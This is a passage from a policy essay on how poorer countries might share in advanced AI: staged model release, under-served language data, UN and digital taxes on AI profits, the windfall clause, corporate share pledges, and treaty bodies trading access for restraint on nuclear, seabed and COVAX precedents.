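This objection is very strong for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic could repair Fable because it controlled the servers, and the US government could cut off foreigners for the same reason. Giving a country a model that no one can take away therefore also means giving up the ability to repair it remotely.

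One reply is to share in stages. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. A developer could publish a model's weights later, once defenders had caught up. But someone has to choose who gets access first, and Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, heard foreign diplomats complain that the project initially admitted only Americans. Anthropic later planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Chatham House warns that shutting out foreign safety institutes also weakens the evidence that governments need in a shared crisis.

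Providers can also screen users. Checking that a health ministry is genuine is much easier than verifying the nationality of millions of individuals, which Anthropic could not do in June. A UN agency could vouch for public bodies in countries that an American company knows little about. But screening works only while the model stays on the provider's servers, so the recipient could still lose access in another withdrawal.

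Poor countries often need an application more than a frontier model. A tool that reads X-rays or warns farmers of crop disease can do a lot of good and is of little use to a hacker. Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for such tools immediately, along with basic digital infrastructure, while governments discuss riskier kinds of sharing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a joint international body that could obtain or build AI systems for neglected users. Applications spread the benefits of AI more than the ability to build it, though, because local engineers learn less from a finished product than from a model they can study and modify.

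Supporters of open models argue that the danger of a release depends on what people can already do without it. A model that finds only the flaws that older public models find adds little risk. Restrictions may also fail to stop the most capable adversaries. CEPA mentions reports that China had gained access to Mythos, and in another article it expected Chinese models with fewer guardrails to match Fable within months. The argument about added risk works for older models but not for the first release of a new dangerous ability, because people did not already have that ability.

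The safest course is probably to keep the most dangerous new models on their developers' servers and to publish the weights once similar abilities are widespread or defenders are ready. A clinic would still get most of what it needs. But the developers and their governments would decide when a model is safe to share, unless other countries can run their own tests.

### Data for under-served languages

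Sharing language data carries much less risk, because a recording of a farmer speaking Yoruba does not help anyone build a weapon. Poorer countries also have language data that the leading companies lack. More than 80% of the world's datasets are skewed towards developed countries, and less than 2% represent sub-Saharan Africa, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026).

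With enough text and speech in their language, local engineers can adapt an open-weight model to it and test foreign models. This data is cheap to store but expensive to collect. If a native speaker paid $5 an hour needs ten hours to transcribe and check one hour of speech, a thousand hours of speech would cost $50,000. Doing the same for 50 languages would cost $2.5 million, not including the cost of finding and recording the speakers. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, a community-led project, aims to reach a billion people with tools in 50 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. Language data stays useful longer than a chip, though slang and medical terms change.

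The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several smaller developers signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi. They promised to improve the testing of AI across languages and cultures, and to share anonymous, aggregated information about how people use AI (The Statesman's *New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments* (2026)). Both commitments are voluntary. Better tests could embarrass a company into improving its models, but only if it publishes poor results as well as good ones.

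In September, a larger group of sixty signatories, including frontier developers, ministries and charities, set a goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. According to WAM (2026), they plan to build shared data under open licences, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect speakers' privacy and consent. Each signatory contributes its own resources and expertise, so the goal depends on their willingness to keep contributing.

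Open licences have a drawback for the people who supply the data, because once a village's recordings are public, OpenAI or Google can use them as freely as a local start-up and has far more compute to profit from them. India's AIKosh, a national collection that held more than 9,500 datasets by early 2026, lets contributors control how others use their data. This control protects contributors better than an open licence does, but it makes the data harder to combine.

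Dennis and colleagues describe a compromise in which a public trust licenses data to developers and receives a percentage of the revenue from the resulting models. A trust for Kinyarwanda speech could let Rwandan universities use the data for free and charge foreign companies. It would have little bargaining power on its own, because Rwanda is a small market and a company could choose to leave the language out. A joint trust for 50 African languages would have more bargaining power.

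## Sharing the profits of AI through taxes and company pledges

A trust for Kinyarwanda speech would earn money from one input to AI, while taxes, company pledges and public stakes could draw on the profits of the whole industry. Model developers have few profits to share yet, so the argument is largely about future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make money, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, and many observers doubted Anthropic's report of a profitable second quarter in 2026.

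### Why the home country collects the tax

Suppose a developer in California sells $10 million of AI subscriptions a year in an African country and makes a $2 million profit. Under a standard tax treaty, the African country can tax that profit only if the developer has an office or other fixed place of business there. A company that sells over the internet doesn't need one, so the United States collects the tax.

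Lyla Latif, a tax lawyer at the University of Nairobi, traces this rule to the 1920s in the taz interview *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*. When the League of Nations discussed who should tax cross-border income, most of today's developing countries were under colonial rule, and nearly everyone at the table came from the United States or Europe. The participants gave the country where a company has its tax residence priority over the country where it does business.

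Companies can also book their profits in a third country with low taxes. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites an estimate that governments lose $480 billion a year to tax abuse, including $311 billion because multinationals shift profits into tax havens. Lower-income countries lose only $47 billion of the total, but that equals 49% of their public health budgets, while rich countries' losses equal 9% of theirs.

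A country that has no tax treaty with the United States can tax the Californian developer under its own law. Many poor countries have no such treaty. *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from the tax research centre ICTD, calculates that treaties cover 83% of high-income countries' imports of services but only 11% of low-income countries'. However, it is hard to collect tax from a company with no staff or property in the country. Most large exporting countries also give their companies no credit for such a tax, so the developer pays tax twice on the same profit and may raise its prices in Africa to make up for it.

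### The UN tax convention

In 2021, in talks led by the OECD, more than 135 countries agreed that countries should be able to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals if those companies have many customers there. Governments have been slow to carry out the deal, and African states, led by Nigeria, pushed for a tax treaty that every country could help negotiate at the UN.

The General Assembly voted in 2024 to allow talks on an international tax agreement, by 125 votes to 9 with 46 abstentions, according to the economist Thomas Piketty's article *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (Internazionale, 2026). Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The European countries that abstained have stayed in the talks.

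Governments are drafting a framework convention of general principles and two protocols with more detailed rules. One protocol covers cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other covers tax disputes. The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Negotiators plan three more rounds before sending the texts to the Assembly in September 2027. A simple majority could then adopt them, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, and developing countries have one. But the treaty would bind only the states that ratify it.

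The United States left the UN tax convention talks in February 2025, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, and Bajpai reports that it intends to oppose whatever they produce. Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, hopes the treaty will be more ambitious without the United States. Its tax coordinator, Tove Maria Ryding, criticises the Europeans, who "mainly seem focused on stripping the document of content". Domani's *L'Africa vuol far pagare più tasse alle multinazionali, ma l'Unione europea frena* reports that the EU was still slowing the talks in Nairobi.

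The convention itself may not redistribute much money. According to *UN tax convention* (2025), Tax Justice Network's running account of the talks, Pakistan warned on the second day in Nairobi that the latest draft gives countries no right to tax and leaves out the fair taxation of multinationals. Kenya presented new wording on behalf of the African states that would add a commitment on the right to tax. If this wording is not adopted, poorer countries will depend on the services protocol for any new revenue from AI.

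### What one rule on digital services would change

The first full draft of the services protocol came out on 20 July 2026. It would let a country tax automated digital services whose users are in that country or generate their data there, even if the provider has no office there. *Nations Want AI Covered In UN Tax Pact's Services Protocol* (Pinner, 2026) reports that governments asked in August for the protocol to cover AI. Covering AI could prevent disputes over which rules apply to it, because the draft has separate rules for automated services and for fees such as a consultant's, and an AI agent can do a consultant's work.

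The draft sets no tax rates, but a formula in the UN's existing model treaty gives an idea of the sums involved. The formula multiplies a company's local revenue by its profit margin and assigns 30% of the result to the users' country. The Californian developer earns $10 million of revenue in the African country at a margin of 20%, so that country could tax $600,000 of the developer's profit. The table assumes that both countries tax profits at 20%.

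| Rule | African country collects | United States collects | Developer pays | African country collects if the developer makes no profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treaty, no local office | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| UN formula, with a US credit for the African tax | $120,000 | $280,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| UN formula, no US credit | $120,000 | $400,000 | $520,000 | $0 |
| 3% tax on revenue, no US relief | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |

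With a tax credit, $120,000 moves from the American treasury to the African one, and the developer pays no more than before. But the American government has left the talks and is unlikely to offer that credit, so for most leading AI companies the money would come from the company or its customers. A Chinese developer may have a better chance of getting a credit, since China voted for the talks.

A tax on revenue is simpler than a tax on profit and raises money even from companies that make a loss, as several AI developers have. But it takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. At a rate of 3%, a developer that made $200,000 on $10 million of sales would owe $300,000, more than its entire profit.

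The draft replaces the 30% formula with a "reasonable allocation" of profits, which ICTD considers too vague. ICTD also finds two gaps. A multinational could leave little profit in the subsidiary that sells the service, or it could station a few employees in the country. In the second case, the government might be able to tax only the income those employees produced.

The governments have also not settled how the protocol would affect existing treaties, which cover more than 80% of cross-border services. If those treaties stayed in force unchanged, the protocol would have little overall effect. By joining, a poor country with few treaties might accept a limit on taxes that it can now set freely. In return, companies would get a credit at home for the taxes they pay there, at least if their home country also joined.

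The sums would be small at first. The leading AI companies take in about $70 billion a year. If a tenth of this came from developing countries, the formula would give those countries a combined $84 million a year, at the margin and tax rate in the table. A 3% tax on that revenue would raise $210 million. Both figures would grow with the industry, and a rule that also covered advertising, cloud services and online shops would raise far more.

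### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

More than a dozen countries already tax digital companies on their local revenue, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). These taxes are compulsory, unlike the voluntary contributions that Guterres suggested for the Global Fund for AI.

France has charged a 3% digital services tax since 2019, and its lawmakers have proposed raising it to 6%. The tax applies to companies with more than €25 million of revenue from the taxed services in France and €750 million worldwide (Jacobs, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). A company with €1 billion of taxable French revenue pays €30 million and would pay €60 million at the higher rate. Digital services taxes mostly cover advertising and online marketplaces, so they may not apply to paid chatbot subscriptions,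 though they would apply to advertising inside a free chatbot. A poor country would need a much lower revenue threshold, because few AI companies earn €25 million there.

On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. He had earlier threatened the same rate on French wine. American officials have argued under several administrations that these taxes single out American firms. European governments reply that old tax rules do not suit companies that earn large revenues in countries where they have little physical presence.

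Trump may not be able to carry out the threat in full. In February the Supreme Court struck down his earlier tariffs on individual countries, and the global 10% tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days under the law he used. Other trade laws may still let him impose the tariffs, and a small exporter would be unwise to rely on a court case. For example, a digital tax might raise $2 million a year for a country that sells $50 million of goods to the United States. If the tariff cut those sales by only a tenth, the country's exporters would lose $5 million in revenue.

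A common tax could reduce this risk, because it is harder to punish many countries than one, and tariffs on many countries would noticeably raise prices for American shoppers. South Centre's *Towards a UN Protocol for Taxing Cross Border Services* (2024) argues that the UN protocol could replace differing national taxes with one standard, which would reduce political tension and companies' costs. The July draft would limit digital services taxes. This should appeal to companies, but it is unlikely to satisfy the US government, which rejects the whole treaty. Each country would also still be tempted to drop the tax in exchange for a separate trade deal with Washington.

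### The windfall clause

A company could also commit to sharing part of its profits before it earns them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a legally binding pledge to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share donated would rise with the company's profit as a percentage of world output, as income tax rates rise with income.

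The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to two companies. The first, the paper's own example, earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. The second earns $200 billion in a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that profit owed | Company with $5 trillion | Company with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
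| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 on the first $268 billion | $0 on the first $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion | $0.8 billion on the remaining $80 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion | None |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | None |
| Total | | $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of profit | $0.8 billion, or 0.4% of profit |

The clause would therefore cost a company very little until it became larger than any company in history. O'Keefe and colleagues chose low early rates so that a signatory could still compete with developers that had not signed. A signatory would also keep at least half of every extra dollar it earned, so it would still have a reason to earn more.

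*The Windfall Clause* argues that signing early is cheap. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the pledge would have cost it an expected $649 million in 2019 terms. This is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor, Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015. The comparison overstates the pledge's relative cost, because the $649 million covers all future payments and Gilead's donation covers one year.

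The low expected cost also makes the clause easier to defend legally. American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts usually let them make donations that are reasonable at the time of the decision. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to share options, which can be worth little when a company grants them and billions when an executive cashes them in.

Both arguments are weaker in 2026, at least for the leading developers. If the chance of a windfall were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be $13 billion, even if the windfall came no sooner, and shareholders would have much more reason to object. No AI company seems to have signed a windfall clause.

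### Anthropic's promise of shares

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it will commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic also counts its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations of shares as part of its contribution. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that together these would dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to the public good.

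If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the first 5% would be $100 billion, more than 30 times the highest target for the Global Fund for AI. This money does not depend on extreme profits, so it could arrive decades before a windfall clause paid out anything.

But Anthropic keeps much more control than it would under a windfall clause. It will own the fund outright, and its board decides whether to add shares. The company has not published the baseline, the fund's governance, who can receive money or when, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. It also has not explained how it will count increases in its value. Suppose its value reached about five times the baseline. If the company measures each 50% increase from the previous one, the board could add 8%, since 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5. If each increase is half the original baseline,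 the board could add 16%.

Anthropic mentions large gifts to charities and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses of the money. Those populations could include Rwandan farmers or American programmers who have lost their jobs. The only problem the announcement discusses in any detail is AI's effect on workers. That focus may favour countries where AI replaces many office jobs.

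### Public stakes for Americans

American politicians have proposed laws that would give the government shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would make AI companies hand half of their equity to a government fund. The fund would pay the public as its holdings grew, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*. Sanders also wants to spend money on housing and other public needs, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

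OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests a much smaller stake. Under his proposal, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the US government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total, according to Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Trump has also discussed public stakes with the industry, but by July nobody had published any details.

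None of these plans would pay people abroad. Sanders argues that companies built AI from the work of creators, and the same argument could support claims from writers, artists and programmers in every country. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats shared profits partly as compensation for the human labour and creativity behind AI.

The choice of recipients greatly affects how much each person would get. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical essay, reports that Sanders puts the value of his fund at $7 trillion. That would be about $20,000 each if divided among some 340 million Americans, or about $850 each if divided among everyone in the world, which is nearly a year's average income in the poorest countries.

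But foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and Americans already have other uses for the money. Hill and Menke calculate that Altman's fund would yield about $1.4 trillion if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% annually. They consider this far too little for the United States alone, where Social Security, the state pension scheme, will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032.

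### Would there be any money, and who would get it?

Competition may leave developers with little profit to share. The price of language models of a given quality has fallen steeply, and if that continues, customers will receive much of the benefit directly. Developers would then owe nothing under a windfall clause, as O'Keefe and colleagues intend, but a 3% tax on revenue would still raise some money. Profits would be harder to share if they went to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which sell to data centres and have few customers in poor countries. A tax on digital services would not cover most of those profits, and a windfall clause would cover them only if the chipmakers signed it too.

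Companies could also move to avoid paying, which is a serious problem for a tax on profits where a company has its headquarters but much less so for a tax based on where its users are. A developer can move its head office to a tax haven and still have the same customers in Nairobi. It could stop serving them, but few companies would give up a $2 million profit to avoid a $120,000 tax. A very small country is at greater risk, because the paperwork alone could cost a developer more than it earns there. Pledges are easier to escape, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about both accounting tricks and companies that break their word.

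Even if companies pay, a government may not spend the money on the people who need it. A health ministry could receive $10 million from an AI tax and lose the same amount from its ordinary budget. Latif hopes that the UN convention's principles will tie taxation to human rights and sustainable development, but the UN has little power to enforce those principles.

Donations could bypass governments and go directly to households, but company executives or trustees would then choose the recipients, and voters can't remove them as they can a finance minister. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. They defend the clause because it needs only a company's consent, not a political majority, and because its money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. They also suggest reducing what a company owes under the clause if its taxes become very high.

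Neither taxes nor donations would give the recipients any power to make decisions about AI. Rwanda could collect a digital tax from Anthropic and receive money from its fund, but would have no more say in which models the company builds or withdraws. Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026) reports that B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, would rather spread the ability to build AI through open-source tools than take a share of the big companies' revenue.

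Sanders' bill is the exception, because the US government would get votes and board seats along with its shares. This would give more power to a government that already has more control over AI companies than any other, except perhaps China's. If it owned half of Anthropic's shares, it might not need an export order to get a model withdrawn from Rwanda, because it could press for the withdrawal through its board seats.

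## Proposed treaty bodies that would trade access for restraint

Unlike money from AI profits, a treaty could give poorer countries a say in how companies build or release AI, because the states that join it can accept inspections and limits that no General Assembly resolution can impose. Under most proposed designs, states that have the technology would share it with states that accept rules on how they use it.

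Maas and Villalobos found 47 proposals for international AI institutions in 2023, according to Natorski. Some proposals predate ChatGPT. In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) called for a single UN regulator funded by a tax on AI companies.

### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, sorts possible institutions into four models, and most later proposals resemble one or more of them. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

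| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main weaknesses | UN equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Climate panel | Political pressure, little research to assess | Scientific Panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | Nuclear and civil aviation agencies | States may not join, and standards may lag behind the technology | None |
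| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build AI for countries that the market neglects | Gavi, the health fund | Could spread dangerous technology; recipients may lack skills and infrastructure | A network of training centres and a proposed fund |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN | Needs access to companies' models, and may draw experts away from those companies | None |

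The Scientific Panel is the closest match to the intergovernmental commission that Ho and colleagues proposed, although its members do not represent governments. The training network does a small part of the proposed collaborative's job, since it shares courses and equipment but not frontier models. The UN has built nothing like the proposed governance organisation, which would restrict states and companies the most.

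Ho and colleagues describe several degrees of monitoring. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check whether governments adopt and enforce good rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does to combat money laundering. Or inspectors could visit large data centres. Governments are less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

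States that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI could be rewarded with membership of the collaborative and access to its models. States could also refuse to import AI from countries that the governance organisation has not certified, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards.

### Newer designs

The UN's Advisory Body concluded in 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to verify and enforce. But on 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to consider founding an institution that would write standards, help to check compliance and convene governments whenever AI reaches certain levels of capability. They also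 wanted every region to have access to trusted testing.

The call does not define those levels of capability and is not binding, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

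The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out a fuller UN-centred design. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and many other Chinese organisations. The General Assembly would give a mandate to a new platform built around the UN's digital office. The platform would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have some authority to oversee their use, while states gradually took on binding duties through conventions. Companies would have to share information about risks as they developed models. The report also calls for international agreement on how to manage chips, compute and data. It criticises export controls too, so Washington would probably see the platform as a limit on its own power.

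*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies more on penalties. An international agency would monitor frontier AI, and a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would keep the most advanced chips from states that did not join. A country would give up some freedom in order to keep buying chips that it can often buy already.

Two other designs would restrain the leaders. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty creating one consortium for the most advanced research, with a broad moratorium on such work elsewhere and benefits shared among members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people before it is safe to do so.

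### When each side gains by joining

Most countries cannot build a frontier model, so they give up little by promising not to, and the promise is worth little to anyone else. But they can offer restraint in other ways, by guarding the models they receive against theft, keeping them out of weapons, letting inspectors into their data centres and refusing to host companies fleeing stricter rules.

Suppose access to frontier AI is worth $8 billion a year to a group of these countries, and inspections and limits cost them $3 billion, so they gain $5 billion by joining. The table shows what the same treaty is worth to the state that holds the technology, in billions of dollars a year.

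| | Holder with a small lead | Holder with a large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the others' restraint | +6 | +1 |
| Cost of sharing access | −4 | −7 |
| Holder's gain | +2 | −6 |
| Other countries' gain | +5 | +5 |
| Combined gain | +7 | −1 |

Trading access for restraint benefits both sides when the leading country's lead is small, because it has good reason to worry about what others will soon be able to do. If the lead is large, the others could not do much harm for years anyway, and sharing gives away a bigger advantage. Even if the other countries then handed over their entire $5 billion gain, the leading country would still be $1 billion worse off.

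A holder rarely knows how long its lead will last. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, it expects to lose $2 billion by joining, so the others would have to offer it between $2 billion and $5 billion in trade, minerals or chip-making equipment. Without such a payment, it would join only if it thought there was at least a 75% chance that its lead was small. The best time to negotiate may therefore be when the holder is unsure about its lead.

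A recipient that secretly ignored the limits would keep the full $8 billion if it went undetected, but would get nothing if inspectors caught it and the holder cut off its access at once. Honesty pays $5 billion, so even imperfect inspections would make cheating unattractive if they had more than a 37.5% chance of catching it.

Trading access for restraint works only if the holder can withdraw the access, which it cannot do once a recipient has an open-weight model. The easiest AI to use as a reward is therefore the kind that runs on a foreign company's servers. With that kind of AI, a recipient such as Rwanda would depend on the company's government as much as it does now. It would be safer only if the treaty also limited the reasons for which a holder could withdraw access.

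The example has one holder, but AI has two, the United States and China, and each would be reluctant to restrain itself unless the other did the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development together.

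### Nuclear technology: inspections for those without weapons

The nuclear bargain is the model for most of these designs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check that they kept this promise. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and expect help with it. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but set no date.

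About 190 states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, since American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many allies less reason to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other checks a year, and about 30 countries run nuclear power stations.

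The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has some 12,000 now, but most of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have arsenals. India never joined the treaty, yet the main supplier countries agreed in 2008 to allow civilian nuclear trade with it. States that had accepted inspections for decades had reason to question what they had gained in return.

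Like nuclear technology, AI depends on an input that only a few suppliers can make, and it has both civilian and military uses. States could also divert AI from the peaceful purposes it was supplied for, as India did with a Canadian research reactor, which it used to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because a thief can copy a model onto a few hard drives. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Data centres are easier to find than models, and Ho and colleagues think the amount of compute that large projects need could help inspectors track them. They also cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed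 level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 100 in four years, and inspectors who watched only the largest sites would soon miss it.

An AI treaty would also have to inspect different states than the NPT does. The NPT's compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons, whereas the most dangerous AI projects are in the leading states. An agency that inspected Kenya and Brazil but not California and Beijing would miss nearly all of them. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) focuses on the leading laboratories. Britain and the United States already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

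The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank might be easier to copy than other parts of the nuclear system. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a country in good standing whose normal supply fails for political reasons can buy from it. An AI equivalent would be a reserve of compute in a neutral country, with good open-weight models ready to run. A health ministry that lost its American or Chinese supplier could use the reserve to keep its clinics' software running. The reserve would not require inspections of frontier laboratories, and a dozen middle-sized countries could set it up by themselves.

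### The seabed: a duty to share technology that did not last

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) went further than anything yet done with AI. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. A company that wanted to mine had to survey an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. The company also had to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market.

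The United States voted against the convention, and most industrial countries did not ratify it. By late 1993 it had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, nearly all from developing countries, which had neither the technology nor the money to mine. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfer of technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures.

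This brought in nearly all the industrial countries. The convention now has about 170 parties, but the United States still has not joined. By 2025 the Authority had issued some 30 contracts to explore and none to mine, so it had no mining income to share. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond any country's jurisdiction.

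As with AI, a small group of companies had the seabed mining technology, and their governments refused to make them hand it over. A treaty that obliged Nvidia to share its chip designs would probably meet the same fate. The 1982 negotiators also had two advantages that AI negotiators lack. Nobody owned the deep seabed or earned money from it, and the Authority could offer mining companies something they wanted, a legal claim to a site that other members would respect. An AI body would have nothing comparable to offer unless governments gave it control over chips or entry to their markets.

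### COVAX: rich countries went first

Gavi, the World Health Organization and a vaccine research fund started COVAX in 2020 to buy and share COVID-19 vaccines. Richer countries could pay to reserve doses, partly as insurance in case their own suppliers failed. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer countries. The organisers aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX delivered fewer than one billion vaccine doses in 2021. Wealthy countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and were ahead in the queue. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian company, and in March 2021, as infections rose in India, the government there held back exports. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. By the time the scheme closed in December 2023, it had shipped nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories, but much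 of this came after the worst of the pandemic.

COVAX asked for no restraint in return for access, so it tests only the access half of the exchange. That half failed in a way that seems similar to the events of June 2026. Production was in a few countries, and one government's order overrode the supplier's promises. A treaty that offered access to AI would need a commitment from the exporting governments as well as the companies.

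AI models are easier to share than vaccines because once a company has trained a model, any number of countries can have a copy, while each vaccine dose can go to only one. Only the chips that run the model are scarce. An AI COVAX could therefore send open-weight models everywhere immediately, and would face a shortage only of computing time.

### Who would control AI under each voting rule

If a treaty body could approve models, order inspections or suspend a member's access, its voting rule would determine who controlled those decisions. In every row of the table except the last, a decision would need a two-thirds majority. The budget shares are what UN members pay for 2025 to 2027, and the compute shares are the panel's figures for the largest known clusters.

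| Rule | US and Chinese votes | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 1 each out of 193 | Any 129 states | Any 65 states |
| Votes by share of the UN budget | US 22%, China 20% | Neither of them alone, nor both together | The two together, or one of them with enough others |
| Votes by share of known compute | US 75%, China 15% | The United States alone | The United States alone |
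| Majorities in two blocs, one with the US and China and one with everyone else | 1 each in a bloc of 2 | Both of them, with 96 of the other 191 | Either of them, or half of the others |

If each state had one vote, countries without frontier AI would control the body. They could require companies to share models or limit their release, even if the United States and China both objected. But small states would have influence far out of proportion to their populations, because the 97 least populous UN members form a simple majority and have less than 5% of the world's people. The United States and China would also have little reason to join, and without them the body could not inspect most frontier laboratories.

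Weighting votes by contribution would make joining much more attractive to the states that contribute most. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, works this way. The United States has about 16.5% of its votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can veto them. In an AI body, the result would depend on what counted as a contribution. Counting compute would make the United States the sole decision-maker. Counting money would let Europe, Japan and the Gulf states buy influence, and counting minerals, language data or skilled people would give poorer countries more votes, though someone would have to decide how many votes each was worth.

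Requiring a separate majority in each bloc protects both sides, as it does on the health fund's board. The seabed negotiators adopted a similar rule in 1994. If the 36 members of the Authority's council cannot reach consensus, most of their important decisions need two thirds of the votes, and a majority within any group of members can block them. The groups include large consumers of the minerals, large investors in mining, large exporters and developing countries. Three of the groups have only four members each, so three states can block a decision.

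The size of each bloc therefore matters as much as the voting rule. If a bloc contains only the United States and China, each has a veto, as in the Security Council. A bloc of seven could add France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which develop models or have a role in the chip supply chain. Four states could then outvote the United States or China. The United States would suspect that the five added states would side against it when they agreed with each other, and China would notice that all five are American allies.

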